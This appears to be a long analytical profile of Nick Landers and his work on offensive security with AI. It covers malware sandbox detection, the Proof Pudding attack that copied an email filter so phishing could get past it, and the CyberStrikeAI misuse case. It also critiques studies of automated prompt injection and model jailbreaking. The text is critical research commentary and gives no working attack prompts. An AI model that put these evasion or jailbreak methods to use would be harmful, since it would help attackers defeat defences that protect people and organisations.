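# Nick Landers on how AI changes offensive hacking

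## Red-team work and the first machine-learning experiments, 2019–2020

Nick Landers is an American security engineer who has worked since 2019 on using artificial intelligence to attack computer systems. His background is in red teams, which organisations hire to test their defences by attacking them as a real intruder would. In 2019 he was technical lead at Silent Break Security, a testing firm in Lehi, Utah, according to *Nick Landers*, his speaker biography for BSidesLV, a Las Vegas security conference. NetSPI, a testing company in Minneapolis, bought the firm in December 2020. Landers became NetSPI's vice president of research, according to his profile at SANS, a security training organisation. He later founded Dreadnode with Will Pearce, a colleague from Silent Break. Dreadnode sells AI tools for offensive security, so both men have a commercial interest in what such tools can do.

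Landers also founded Dark Side Ops, a series of courses in writing malware for red teams. According to the description of Black Hat's *Dark Side Ops* (2019), ready-made hacking tools hide the real work from their users and leave them stuck when a defence gets in the way. Students therefore received source code and modified it in the labs to build their own backdoors and channels for sending commands to a compromised machine. One student, lystena (2019), reviewed a companion course of 11 labs over two days in *Venturing into the Dark* and agreed with the premise, noting that unmodified open-source tools often fail against a modern Windows machine. But if a defender captures and studies a custom tool, the team that wrote it may have to write another, and Landers and Pearce did their most thorough early work on a problem that arose from this risk.

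### What an operator does

The operator is the person who chooses and runs each step of a red-team attack. In *Machine Learning for Offensive Security*, Pearce, Landers and Fulda (2020) divide the job into five stages. The operator first gathers email addresses and maps the machines that the organisation exposes to the internet. The second stage is initial access, either through a phishing email that persuades an employee to open a malicious file or through an exploit, which is code or input that uses a software flaw to do something the software should not allow. The third stage is making access to that first machine stable, so as not to lose it, and the fourth is looking for higher privileges. In the last stage, the operator pursues the goal of the attack by moving to the servers that matter and, for instance, copying data out.

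Much of this work is clerical. On each newly phished computer, the Silent Break operators collected a process list, the list of running programs, and read it by eye. They used it to work out what security software the machine had, whether it belonged to a company network and whose account they had landed in, before deciding whether to go on. Deeper inside a network, an operator has to keep track of which accounts have rights over which machines. On *Episode 13* of a SpecterOps podcast, veteran red teamers recalled doing this in Excel, and one thought, but wasn't certain, that the data had outgrown the spreadsheet. Setting up the servers for an attack is routine enough that the labs in lystena's course began by automating it. Those labs also covered the search for unknown flaws, which is much harder to make routine, and none of the experiments that Landers and Pearce announced in 2019 attempted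 it.

Landers has worked on both hacking with AI and AI red teaming, which are easy to confuse. Hacking with AI means using AI to attack ordinary computers and networks. Today the AI is usually an agent, a language model that repeatedly uses tools and acts on the results to reach a goal. In 2019 it could be a model small enough to learn from a few hundred examples. AI red teaming means attacking an AI system to find how it fails, and the attacker may be a person or an agent. It draws on adversarial machine learning, the study of how to fool or copy machine-learning models or extract information from them. Most of what Landers and Pearce showed in 2019 was hacking with AI; the exception was Proof Pudding, an attack on the model inside an email filter.

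### The two talks of 2019

Landers and Pearce spoke at two hacker conferences in 2019, BSides Las Vegas on 7 August and DerbyCon on 7 September. Both talks started from an imbalance between defenders, who had data from millions of machines and products that learned from it, and attackers, who had only what they picked up on the job and could seldom share it. In the DerbyCon talk, *42*, they asked whether machine learning could assist an operator, and then whether it could become one (Landers and Pearce, 2019). Machine learning was still a sideline for Landers, whose Black Hat talk that summer, *Flying a False Flag*, dealt with the conventional craft of hiding a red team's traffic inside services that the target already trusts.

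In the Las Vegas talk, *Scheming with Machines*, Pearce and Landers (2019) announced four experiments. The simplest, which involved no prediction, compiled statistics on operators from the team's own session logs to see how people and tools could work more efficiently.

Command sequences from past operations also fed a recommender that suggested an operator's next command during a job. Such a model learns which commands tend to follow which. If operators who list a machine's shared folders usually go on to search them, it suggests the search the next time someone lists the folders. That could save time and remind a junior operator of the usual move. It would also encourage operators to repeat old habits, since the logs don't show whether the team's choices were wise, and a recommender trained on old networks is of little use on an unfamiliar one. The talk's abstract gives no accuracy figure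 for the recommender and no measured gain from the statistics. Class Central's *Scheming with Machines* lists 17 chapters for the recording. Several are about sandboxes and none has a title that mentions operator logs or recommended commands, so neither the recommender nor the statistics seems to have taken up much of the hour.

Reinforcement learning was the most ambitious of the four. A program that learns this way tries actions instead of copying examples. It receives a numerical reward when an action turns out well, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that earned more. Pearce and Landers wanted to teach malware to pivot, or move from one compromised machine to the next. Here the input is the information available to the malware on its current machine, the output is its next action, and the reward comes when it gets further into the network.

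A learning program may fail thousands of times before it does anything sensible, so a client's live network is unsuitable for training. The usual alternative is simulation. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) introduced CyberBattleSim, a free toolkit in which programs learn by reinforcement to attack a simulated company network. Microsoft calls the simulation highly abstract, so a program that masters it may still fail on a real network.

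A rival method needed no machine learning. In *Six Degrees of Domain Admin*, Robbins had shown in 2016 how to treat the accounts, machines and permissions of a Windows network as a graph and compute a route through it to the administrators' accounts. If the map is complete, ordinary path-finding returns the shortest route, and a learned policy can at best find the same one. Learning has more to offer when the map has gaps. The DerbyCon talk may have been meant for that case, because it included code that used fuzzy logic to infer who controls what in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of a company's users and machines. Fuzzy logic uses degrees of truth between 0 and 1 instead of yes and no. The abstracts report no result for either technique.

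### Telling a sandbox from a real computer

The pair published full data and results for only one of the four experiments, sandbox detection. Many email-security products open suspicious attachments in a sandbox, a controlled machine where analysts can watch what a file does. Malware writers respond by adding checks for signs of a real user's computer, such as a keyboard or recently used files. Defenders learn these checks, and some have become so common in malware that their presence reveals that a file is malicious.

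In NetSPI's 2018 *Machine Learning for Red Teams, Part 1*, Pearce proposed using the process list to detect sandboxes, because operators already collected it. He reduced each list to three numbers: the process count, the user count, and the number of processes per user. One sandbox had 33 processes under 4 users, or 8.25 per user, while a machine that was not a sandbox had 157 processes under one user. He trained a small neural network on 190 lists and tested it on three machines: an ordinary computer on which the team ran the test document, and two sandboxes that opened the document after the team uploaded it to online malware scanners. It classified all three correctly, which is encouraging but weak evidence given the size of the test.

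Pearce and Landers wrote the 2020 paper with Nancy Fulda of Brigham Young University. It doubled the data to 384 lists, all sent back by the team's phishing payloads. The team judged that 324 came from real computers and 60 from sandboxes.

| Average per machine | Real computers (324) | Sandboxes (60) |
|---|---|---|
| Processes | 89.2 | 30.6 |
| Users | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Processes per user | 57.2 | 12.9 |

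An office worker's computer runs more processes than a sandbox because the worker has a browser, a spreadsheet and a music player open at once, while a sandbox boots, runs the attachment and shuts down. Most sandboxes also still ran Windows 7, which starts fewer processes than Windows 10. Under an ordinary Windows account, the process list shows the owners of only that account's processes, so it shows one user. Under an administrator's account, it shows the owners of all processes, and most sandboxes run attachments as administrator. The user count is a weak clue by itself, since the averages of 2.5 and 2.9 are nearly the same.

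The paper gives two example machines. One has 40 processes and 4 users, or 10 processes per user. The other has 220 processes and 1 user, or 220 per user. The first model, a decision tree, compares these numbers with a series of cut-off values learned from the training data. It would lean towards "sandbox" for the first machine and "real" for the second. The other model, a small neural network, passes the three numbers through layers of weighted sums and adjusts the weights over 500 rounds of training. The tree scored 94.80% and the network 92.71%. The team preferred the tree because a person can see how it reaches a result.

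Those percentages make the method look better than it was. The team tested the tree on a held-out fifth of the data, 77 machines, of which 67 were real and 10 were sandboxes. Answering "real" every time would have been right for 67 of the 77, or 87%. The tree was right on 73. It mistook one real computer for a sandbox, which would lose the attacker one victim, and three sandboxes for real computers, which would expose the malware to an analyst three times. Pearce and colleagues say that avoiding the second kind of error matters far more, and they call the tree's combined score on sandboxes lower than acceptable. That is hard to reconcile with their claim in the introduction that both models are "accurate enough to trust with automated malware deployment decisions". Ten sandboxes is also a tiny sample, so the true detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

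No whole number of correct answers out of 77 gives the network's score of 92.71% (71 gives 92.2% and 72 gives 93.5%). The score probably comes from a different set of machines or an average of several runs, so the tree's two-point lead may mean nothing. A more serious problem is that the models learned to agree with the team's own judgement. Analysts labelled each machine by reading its process list, and the features were chosen because those analysts relied mostly on process count and user context. The models are therefore useful for sparing people the reading, but their scores don't independently test whether the analysts' judgement was correct.

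The paper acknowledges that sandbox makers could upgrade to Windows 10 overnight and make the data worthless. An analyst could also obtain a copy of the malware by feeding false values to the server that decides whether to release it. That second risk looks serious in the later version of the tool that moohax describes in *Deep-Drop*. The server requires only the three numbers, so a defender who knows how the check works needs only to send plausible ones.

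### Proof Pudding

Proof Pudding was an attack on a machine-learning system. The security company Proofpoint sells a filter that scores incoming email, and in 2019 the scores appeared in the email headers, the technical lines included with each message. Anyone who collected enough headers could train their own model to give the same scores, study it to learn which features earned good scores, and write emails with those features. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the US government's record of the flaw, describes the attack this way.

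The copy is valuable because the attacker can test messages on it in private and without limit, whereas every trial message to the real filter risks raising an alarm. An attack that works on the copy may fail on the original, but it will often succeed because the copy was trained to reproduce the original's results. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the researchers got past the live system. Neither database gives a success rate. AVID also lists the attack as a case study in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the research organisation MITRE. The pair's purpose, though, was ordinary hacking; they wanted to get phishing emails through to people behind the filter. "It lacked any of the normal academic rigor, but it worked," the founders said later in Decibel's *Dreadnode*, a joint interview on their investor's website in which Pearce does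 the talking.

The experiments in hacking with AI achieved less. Silent Break turned the subject into a training programme, and NetSPI listed "offensive machine learning" among the courses it was acquiring with the firm. But the only experiment with a published measurement did a job that operators could already do by eye, and it missed too many of the machines it was meant to detect. In the Decibel interview, the founders said of command prediction, sandbox detection and path-finding, "It was all cool, but it lacked the 'so what' moment."

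## What he has said about language models and hacking since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and early in 2023 reporters began asking security companies whether criminals would benefit. Landers, by then NetSPI's vice president of research, made his fullest comment that February in Digital Journal's *What cybersecurity risk to AI chatbots pose?*. He said that engineers had used machine learning heavily for about ten years, and that he did not expect advanced language models to "significantly change the AI/ML threat landscape in the short term". He did expect their popularity to make some attackers wonder how to misuse them, if they weren't wondering already.

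Landers worried more about the companies adopting the technology. He said engineers were rushing to deploy models without knowing how to secure them, and were ignoring years of good practice. He expected both attackers and defenders to use AI, but said defenders had "a huge head start at present". He gave no reason, but the remark recalls the imbalance in data that he and Pearce had described in 2019. He predicted that security vendors would add tools for spotting machine-written content during the year, and that attempts to use models to detect other models would continue. He recommended defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't let an attacker through.

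NetSPI's *The CyberWire*, a repost of a newsletter item from 9 February, includes a shorter version of the comment alongside remarks by two of Landers's colleagues. One of them, Nabil Hannan, warned that AI-based penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) could give organisations a false sense of security. Landers didn't address that question in his comment.

In SecurityWeek's *Cyber Insights 2023*, Andrew Patel of the security company WithSecure expected large models to have little or no effect on security that year, because they were too expensive and impractical for attackers or defenders. Alex Polyakov of Adversa AI disagreed and expected attackers to exploit serious flaws in AI systems on a massive scale. In the same article, Landers argued that nobody can fully anonymise data without destroying its value for training, so models already contain private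 information that an attacker might extract. His January forecast, preserved in NetSPI's *eWeek*, mentioned the use of machine learning in network attacks and social engineering, but its actual prediction was a growing list of published vulnerabilities in products that contain machine learning.

NetSPI turned that concern into a service on 8 August 2023, when it launched penetration testing for machine-learning systems, including language models (NetSPI, 2023). Its consultants would try known attacks on a client's model, such as adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model give a wrong answer), and advise on developing and training models securely. Landers said the aim was to help customers "innovate with confidence". NetSPI therefore had a commercial reason to stress the risks of insecure deployment, although Landers had been interested in attacks on models since Proof Pudding.

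On 1 September he also took part in a SANS forum on ChatGPT. The organisers' abstract, in SANS Institute's *AI & ChatGPT Solutions Forum 2023* (2023), describes attackers already using AI to write malware and find vulnerable systems. NetSPI advertised his appearance with much the same text and attributed no particular argument to him.

### The founding of Dreadnode

Landers and Pearce founded Dreadnode in 2023, according to OODA Loop's company profile, with Pearce as chief executive and Landers as chief technology officer. Pearce had previously led the AI red team at NVIDIA. Their first platform, Crucible, hosted online challenges in which people attacked AI systems. Thousands of people took part, and the founders say the platform collected about 10 million data points on how people attack and misuse AI.

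The company then added Strikes, a training ground where customers build and test hacking agents, and Spyglass, a toolkit for AI red teaming. Dreadnode also publishes free software, including Rigging, a library for building agents, and Dyana, a sandbox that runs a model file and monitors it for hidden malicious behaviour.

SecurityWeek's *Offensive AI Startup Dreadnode Secures $14M to Stress-Test AI Systems* reported that the company would spend its new funding on two products, Strikes and Spyglass. The investors included Decibel and In-Q-Tel, a fund that invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies. Startup Intros' *Series A funding round for Dreadnode raising $14M in February 2025* (2025) dates the round to that month. The founders' fullest statement of why they started the company is an undated interview with Decibel. It probably dates from around February 2025, because the page announces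 Decibel's investment and describes both products as just launching.

The interview uses "we" almost throughout, so the argument that follows is the founders' joint position. The wording may be mostly Pearce's, because the "I" that occasionally appears is his. He says that he grew up in Kentucky and that "Nick grew up in a small town in Utah".

### The argument for building offensive AI

The founders make their case across several answers. Put in order, it runs:

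1. AI is dual-use, meaning that the same technology can help or harm.
2. If they don't explore how AI can attack computer systems, someone else will, probably with bad intentions.
3. Agents will soon carry out whole attacks at machine speed.
4. Defences will need to respond just as automatically.
5. So people with good intentions should have offensive AI, and should have it early.

The founders' Decibel interview illustrates dual use with the Win32 API, the functions that programs call to get things done in Windows. Hospital software can use those functions to help staff see more patients, and ransomware can use them to lock up files. The example is accurate, but it makes attack tools seem more benign than they are. Almost everyone who calls a Windows function has an ordinary purpose, whereas an attack agent has few lawful uses outside research and tests that the target's owner has agreed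 to, so a much higher proportion of its use could be harmful.

The founders' forecast about agents is more specific. They imagine an agent that plans a phishing campaign, builds the fake website, sends thousands of emails, steals login details and then gains higher privileges. That would cover the middle of the operator's job as the 2020 paper divided it, but not the final step of reaching the servers the attacker is after. They say "it won't be long" but give no date or measurement.

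If such an attack takes minutes, an analyst who reads the alert an hour later is too late, so it makes sense that the founders think defence must be automatic too. But that alone doesn't justify building attack tools. For that, they rely on an old saying in their trade, "offense drives defense", meaning that the sooner defenders understand an exploit, the sooner they can detect it and respond.

That works well for an exploit that stays the same, which a tester can reproduce and a defender can write a rule to recognise. It works less well against an agent that writes new code during an attack. The founders only hint at a better argument, which is that a company can't know whether its automatic defence is fast enough until it has tried it against an equally fast attacker. It would rather do that in a rehearsal with a hired attacker than in a real attack.

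Even then, the conclusion holds only if the good side gets the tools first and the tools don't spread to everyone else. The second condition failed badly with CyberStrikeAI.

### CyberStrikeAI

CyberStrikeAI was an open-source platform for penetration testing with AI. Its page carried a notice that it should be used only on systems that the user owned or had explicit permission to test. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought the project towards the end of September 2026 and withdrew the open-source version about two months later because attackers were using it.

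By then, users of the code-sharing site GitHub had made more than 1,300 forks, separate copies that anyone can keep developing. ThreatBook removed the original, but independent forks stayed online, and it could only warn people about them.

Researchers at the security company Kaspersky described a campaign against educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries. After breaking in, the attackers used CyberStrikeAI and went from exploring the network to controlling the whole domain, the group of accounts and machines that a Windows network manages centrally. Italy's cyber response team, warning about agentic tools more generally, said agents had combined minor weaknesses into complex attacks and written malicious code on the spot to get past security software. In its view, even poorly organised attackers could now work at a scale that used to depend on skilled operators.

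This weakens the premise that "someone else will" build offensive AI, at least as the founders put it. They worried about builders with bad intentions. CyberStrikeAI's developers presented it as a tool for authorised testing, but once the code was public, other people downloaded it and used it to cause harm.

Somebody else did build offensive AI, however, and more than once. The Italian and Swiss authorities also named ARTEX, CAIRN, PentAGI and DeepSeek Harness in their warnings, so an attacker who lost CyberStrikeAI had alternatives. A year earlier, in *Offensive AI Con*, Aitel (2025) had reported from a new conference on the subject in San Diego. One talk that impressed him presented Cyber-AutoAgent, a free agent for testing web applications. Its makers claimed it at least matched the published score of XBOW, a commercial competitor, on XBOW's own test set.

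The premise is right as a prediction, but it's a poor excuse for releasing any particular tool. A new tool may be easier to use than the existing ones, or arrive sooner, and so help attackers who would otherwise have failed. It is unknown how many of CyberStrikeAI's victims would have escaped if the attackers had had only the other tools, and The Hacker News gives no estimate.

How far the same risk applies to Dreadnode depends on how it releases its software. Dreadnode's *Overview* describes a program that users install and log in to, and can then run against any target they're authorised to test. CyberStrikeAI has a similar rule about permission, but Dreadnode's login presumably lets the company shut out a customer who breaks the rule, whereas nobody can recall a fork of CyberStrikeAI. Rigging, the free library, has no such check, but it's a general kit for building agents, and a developer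 would have to do a lot of work to turn it into something like CyberStrikeAI.

Decibel asked the founders how they dealt with "the obvious risks" in their product. They repeated the last step of their argument, that all digital attack and defence will become autonomous and they want people who mean well to have these capabilities. In their reply, they didn't explain how Dreadnode chooses its customers, or what it would do if a customer misused the tools or a copy leaked. Their argument carries some weight if the company sells only to defenders it has checked, but very little for code that anyone can download.

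### What was obvious, and when

In the interview, the founders say that the trajectory of AI in offensive security was "immediately obvious" when GPT-1 and GPT-2 came out (early OpenAI language models, released in June 2018 and February 2019). This is hard to reconcile with Landers's caution in February 2023, when he expected no significant change in the short term even though the far more capable ChatGPT was already in public use.

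Both can be true, since Landers limited his forecast to the short term, and a person can be sure where a technology is heading but expect little from it within a year. Still, his emphasis changed a great deal. In 2023 he urged people to pay less attention to the "malicious actors with ChatGPT" story. Two years later he and Pearce were giving investors a version of that story as a reason for their company to exist. Models had improved enormously in between, which is a good reason to change one's mind. He had also moved from a company that tested AI systems for flaws to one that built AI for attacking. The interview doesn't mention any change of view, so it's hard to know how much weight to give each explanation.

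The founders' memory of the order of events also looks unreliable. They place GPT-1 after their early experiments, but both models were out before the talks of August and September 2019. The experiments announced in Las Vegas that August relied on session logs, process lists and reinforcement learning. If language models had made the future obvious to the founders at once, their work did not reflect it until later.

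"We" may also mean mainly Pearce. The founders go on to say that NVIDIA offered them almost unlimited computing power and told them to tackle the hardest problem they could think of, and it was Pearce who had led the AI red team there. The 2023 comment is better evidence of what Landers himself expected, because he made it at the time and under his own name.

### Interviews, conferences and vulnerability research

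Since the company's founding, Pearce seems to have done most of its public speaking. He gave the statement on the funding round and was the guest on CyberScoop's *Will Pearce on the ever-changing field of offensive AI security*. He and a colleague, Brad Palm, also appeared on the podcast Found In The Rockies, whose episode notes compare AI's effect on hacking to the move from muskets to machine guns. Neither that comparison nor the interviews are evidence of Landers's views.

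Landers gave an interview to Hyrum Anderson, the chief technology officer of Robust Intelligence, a company that worked on AI security. According to the summary in the company's *AI Security Interview Series*, he drew on his red-team experience to discuss how best to defend AI systems, so the interview, like his 2023 comments, was about protecting AI rather than using it to hack.

Offensive AI Con, which Aitel attended in 2025, is invitation-only and did not record that year's talks. Aitel doesn't mention Landers, and neither does *Offensive AI Con 2026*, Help Net Security's notice for the next year's meeting, so the conference adds nothing to what Landers is known to have said.

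He has said little in public about using AI to find unknown flaws in software, though he has experience of finding flaws by conventional means. NetSPI's list of his work includes a flaw in Microsoft's Power Platform, a set of tools for building business applications, that let an attacker run code and reach other customers' data, and an article about abusing Kerberos, a Windows login protocol, to gain higher privileges on a machine. But his forecast of more published vulnerabilities in 2023 was about flaws in AI products, and even the machine-speed attack in the Decibel interview begins with a phishing email. OODA Loop describes Dreadnode's mission as matching or exceeding people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but this company ambition gives little indication of how Landers thinks it could be done. Others were already showing results at the 2025 conference, where Aitel watched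 Ruikai Peng and Olivier Laflamme demonstrate a method that used language models to analyse compiled programs and found a previously unknown flaw in the firmware of a popular consumer device.

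## Measuring how much of an operator's work AI can do, 2025–2026

In three Dreadnode papers from 2025 and 2026, Landers and his co-authors tried to measure how much of a red-teamer's work scripts and language models can take over. All three cover AI red teaming, which targets AI systems such as chatbots rather than company networks. He is fifth of seven authors on the first, third of four on the second and last of three on the third. The papers don't list individual contributions, so the findings can't be attributed to him alone.

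### Scripts and hand-typed attacks on Crucible

The first paper's data came from Crucible, which hosts capture-the-flag challenges, practice hacking tasks that a player solves by recovering a hidden string called the flag. In a typical challenge, a chatbot has the flag in its instructions, along with an order to keep it secret, and the player has to get the chatbot to reveal it.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users could type into a chat window or send messages from a program, for which Crucible supplied sample code. The paper's main measure is whether a given user ever solved a given challenge. Users who automated at least some of their attempts on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who worked only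 by hand. The paper gives the share of users who automated as 5.2%, but its counts fit 5.2% of the roughly 6,600 user-challenge pairs.

Automation should help because it allows many more attempts, and only 1.97% of individual messages worked. If each message had that chance independently, the probability of at least one success in *n* messages would be 1 − (1 − 0.0197)ⁿ. That is about 15% for 8 messages, the average for a manual session, and about 76% for 72, an estimate of the average for an automated one. The paper gives 472.5, but 868 automated sessions of that size would total about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the whole dataset. Subtracting the manual attempts from the dataset and dividing the rest among the automated sessions gives roughly 72 each. Real attempts aren't independent and some challenges are far harder than others, so the calculation only illustrates how much volume can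 help. On one challenge, a chatbot in front of a database, a user's script first succeeded on its 614th attempt, which is more messages than almost anyone would type by hand.

Britain's AI Security Institute describes a much larger contest that supports the same conclusion. Participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents. Just over 3% worked, yet nearly all the agents broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 tries.

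Volume helps, but the 22-point gap may partly reflect the skill of the people who automate. Choice of challenge doesn't explain the gap, because automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, though some of those rates rest on one or two people. Someone who can write an attack script probably knows more about language models than someone who can't, and Mulla and colleagues neither control for skill nor compare the same users with and without scripts. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* gives the view of a winner of a contest that took entries through Crucible. The winner says Crucible was the easiest way to take part, but a rival tool's automatic testing greatly helped those willing to take on the harder tool.

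Users' commitment also affects the comparison. The team's first sorting rule treated any session of ten or fewer messages as manual, so a visitor who typed three messages and left counts as a manual failure. Few people write a script and then quit after three messages. Users who mixed the two methods on a challenge count as automated, even if they typed the winning message themselves. However, people who are failing by hand may turn to a script as a last resort, which probably lowers the automated success rate. That would explain why the mixed group solved 63.1% of its challenges and the purely automated group 76.9%.

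Automation very likely helps, but the gap probably overstates what an average Crucible user would gain from a script. Randomly assigning scripts to users would show how much they gain. The closest existing test is in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which compared people and an automated attacker on the same scenarios. The automated attacker succeeded in 84% of them and the people in 13%. This comparison avoids the bias that arises when users choose whether to automate, but GPT‑Red is a model that OpenAI trained for the job with an enormous amount of computing power, so its results are a poor guide to what a hobbyist's script can do.

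### AIRTBench

In the Crucible data, a person decided what to try, even when a script sent the messages. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 language models could solve 70 Crucible challenges on their own.

Each model starts with the same description and sample code that a human player gets. It writes Python, a program runs the code and returns the output or error message, and the model uses that to write its next code. This continues until the model submits the right flag or reaches 100 steps, and it can't stop early. Every model except GPT-4.5 had ten runs at each challenge. GPT-4.5 averaged about five because OpenAI withdrew it during the testing.

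Crucible checks each flag cryptographically, so a plausible wrong answer gets no credit. The models submitted 73,182 wrong flags in total. Some were made up, including one from Gemini 2.5 Pro that ended with the word "final" repeated three times.

| Model | Challenges solved (of 70) | Runs solved | Average cost per run | Total cost per solved run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 | 46.9% | $6.70 | $14.29 |
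| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 34.3% | $12.22 | $35.64 |
| GPT-4.5 | 34 | 36.9% | $86.40 | $234.24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 16.9% | $0.13 | $0.80 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 1.0% | $0.10 | $9.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0% | $0.82 | – |

The last column spreads the cost of failed runs over the successful ones, and most of the spending went to failed runs. Claude's failed runs cost $11.92 on average, compared with 77 cents for successful ones, because it kept going until it ran out of steps. Its average cost per run ranged from about 2 cents on the easiest challenges to $25 on one it never solved. Ten runs at a challenge cost about $67 on average.

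Claude succeeded in 62% of its runs at prompt injection, which means giving a model instructions that override its developer's. It succeeded in only 26% of its runs at system exploitation, which includes making an AI agent run commands on its host machine. Across all the models, the success rate fell from 31.7% on easy challenges to 1.8% on hard ones.

A low score didn't always mean a model was bad at hacking. Qwen 32B solved two challenges, but it made syntax errors in 99.6% of its runs, often in the tags that marked code for the surrounding program to execute. The paper exaggerates the lead of closed models. It names Llama 4 Scout as the best "truly open-source" model, with seven challenges solved, although DeepSeek R1, which the paper lists as open, solved 29.

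In one challenge, called "turtle", the target is an assistant that writes code for a simple drawing program, and the attacker has to get it to produce code with a dangerous security flaw. In its successful run, Claude first set up its connection to the target. By the middle of the run it was sending batches of well-known tricks, all of which the target rejected. It then switched to a simpler approach, received a reply containing the flag, and submitted it on the thirtieth turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 41 steps to find a different way in, and Llama 4 Scout took 6 to find a third. Each of the three models succeeded in one run out of ten. Claude's runs cost $4.93 each, so its one success cost about $49.

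Dawson and colleagues claim that models were more than 5,000 times faster than people on hard challenges, but the comparison is badly skewed. Claude solved "turtle" in 8.9 minutes, while the four people who solved it took an average of 1,296.5 hours, or 54 days. The human figure appears to be the calendar time that Mulla and colleagues used, which runs from a person's first attempt to the successful one and includes time away from the challenge. The median for successful users in the first paper was 22 minutes. The models' times also leave out their failed runs. Models were probably faster on the challenges they could solve, but by a factor closer to 10 than 5,000.

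In mid-2025, people could also still solve some challenges that every model working alone failed. One was the chatbot with the database, which 11 of 26 users in the first paper solved, all with some automation.

These scores are now out of date. As of June 2026, Dreadnode had not updated its public dataset of AIRTBench results since 17 June 2025, so there are no newer scores to compare them with. Many of the targets were old even then, because they ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Attack and defence have both advanced a lot since. By July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced up to GPT-5.5, but that only 0.05% of its direct prompt injections worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained against GPT-Red.

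### From building attacks to choosing goals

Capture-the-flag challenges have one right answer, but a company that hires an AI red team usually has a vaguer question, such as whether its model will help someone write malware. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) present an agent for this work in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. They argue that free tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT already contain plenty of attacks but leave the operator to write the code that selects, combines and runs them. As the number of known techniques grows, operators spend more time on this code and less on the target.

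With the Dreadnode agent, the operator types a goal in plain English and names the model to attack. The agent picks from a catalogue of more than 45 attack strategies, 450 transforms and 130 scorers. A strategy is a procedure for searching for a message that works, a transform changes the form of a request while keeping its aim, and a scorer judges the reply. The agent combines its choices in a Python script and runs it. An attacker model proposes a message, the target answers, a judge model scores the answer from 0 to 1, and the attacker model uses the score to improve its next message. Afterwards the agent sorts the results by severity and writes a report. The operator can read it and reply with something like "try a different attack", without explaining the job again. The agent itself runs on a general-purpose model, and Dreadnode's *Case Study* gives Claude Opus 4.6 as an example.

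Dreadnode claims that the operator's work moves from building attacks to choosing goals and judging results. In its product documentation, *AI Red Teaming*, the company promises customers that they will spend their time "running attacks and reading findings". Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes the same division of labour in other recent systems.

An agent that needs no code from its operator conflicts somewhat with the case Landers's malware course made against ready-made tools, because it hides more of the work than any of those tools did. This is partly offset by the agent's editable scripts, which an operator who can read Python can use to see what it did and change it, though an operator who has only ever typed goals may not be able to.

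### The test on Llama Scout

The team tried the agent on Llama 4 Scout, the Meta model that had solved 7 challenges as an attacker in AIRTBench. The operator asked for 68 goals covering harmful content and unfair bias. The agent used three attack strategies with four transforms, and also with none. It ran 674 attacks, totaling 7,727 trials, in about three hours with no human-written code. The paper reports an attack success rate of about 85%.

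The three-hour figure is believable, but the "weeks" in the paper's subtitle, *From Weeks to Hours*, were not measured. Dheekonda and colleagues say the test "directly validates" the claim, but they didn't time anyone doing the same job without the agent. A fair baseline would be an expert using PyRIT, who might need only a short script for a regular grid of goals, strategies and transforms. They concede that a full assessment would take longer than three hours. They say even comprehensive ones finish in days in the company's own operations, but again give no figures. They also say nobody has formally tested the agent's choice of attacks against an expert's. The agent surely saves some typing, but how much time it saves a competent operator is unknown.

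The 85% needs more care. It equals 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks, and a finding is any attack whose best score reached 0.3. The paper also sorts the 674 attacks by outcome:

| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak (the model fully did what its safety training should prevent) | 401 | 59.5% |
| Partial compliance | 20 | 3.0% |
| Refusal | 253 | 37.5% |

Jailbreaks and partial successes total 421, so the headline figure of 573 must include at least 152 attacks that the platform itself classed as refusals. The lowest severity band, with scores from 0.3 up to 0.5, also contains exactly 152 findings. If "success" means that the model did what the attacker asked, the appropriate rate is 59.5%, and even that was reached after an average of about 11 trials per attack.

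Dreadnode doesn't use the term consistently either. The paper gives the three strategies success rates of 96%, 100% and 100%. These can't average to 85%, so they must measure something else, perhaps the share of goals that a strategy achieved at least once. In Dreadnode's *Quickstart*, a rate of 80% means that 80% of trials jailbroke the target. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) says that red teaming has no standard definition of success, and argues that automation should therefore support human judgement instead of replacing it.

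All of these figures depend on an AI judge, which AIRTBench didn't need because a flag is either right or wrong. Here the same model, Kimi K2, was both attacker and judge, so any blind spot it has about what counts as harmful would affect both roles. The attacker also keeps revising its messages to raise the judge's score, and the platform keeps the best result, so replies that the judge overrates are more likely to end up as findings. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can invent things or overstate severity, for instance by scoring a hedged answer as a full jailbreak. Their remedy is to let a human operator reclassify any finding, after which the platform recalculates the totals. But they don't report how many of the 573 findings a person checked, or how often that person agreed with the judge. Having two people label a random hundred would have taken little effort and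 made the count far more useful.

Llama Scout still plainly has weak defences. Many attacks worked without a transform, and the judge would have to be very inaccurate to count 401 jailbreaks if the model had been refusing. The test is decent evidence that the agent can find a weak model's failures quickly, but it can't establish a precise rate.

The paper leaves people to decide what to probe, how to interpret the findings and how much risk to accept. The results show why interpretation still takes work. The judge gave the top score of 1.0 both to a ransomware program and to a job advertisement that used gendered language. The platform ranked the advertisement one step lower in severity, but a client would still need someone to explain that the two call for very different responses.

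### What carries over to ordinary networks

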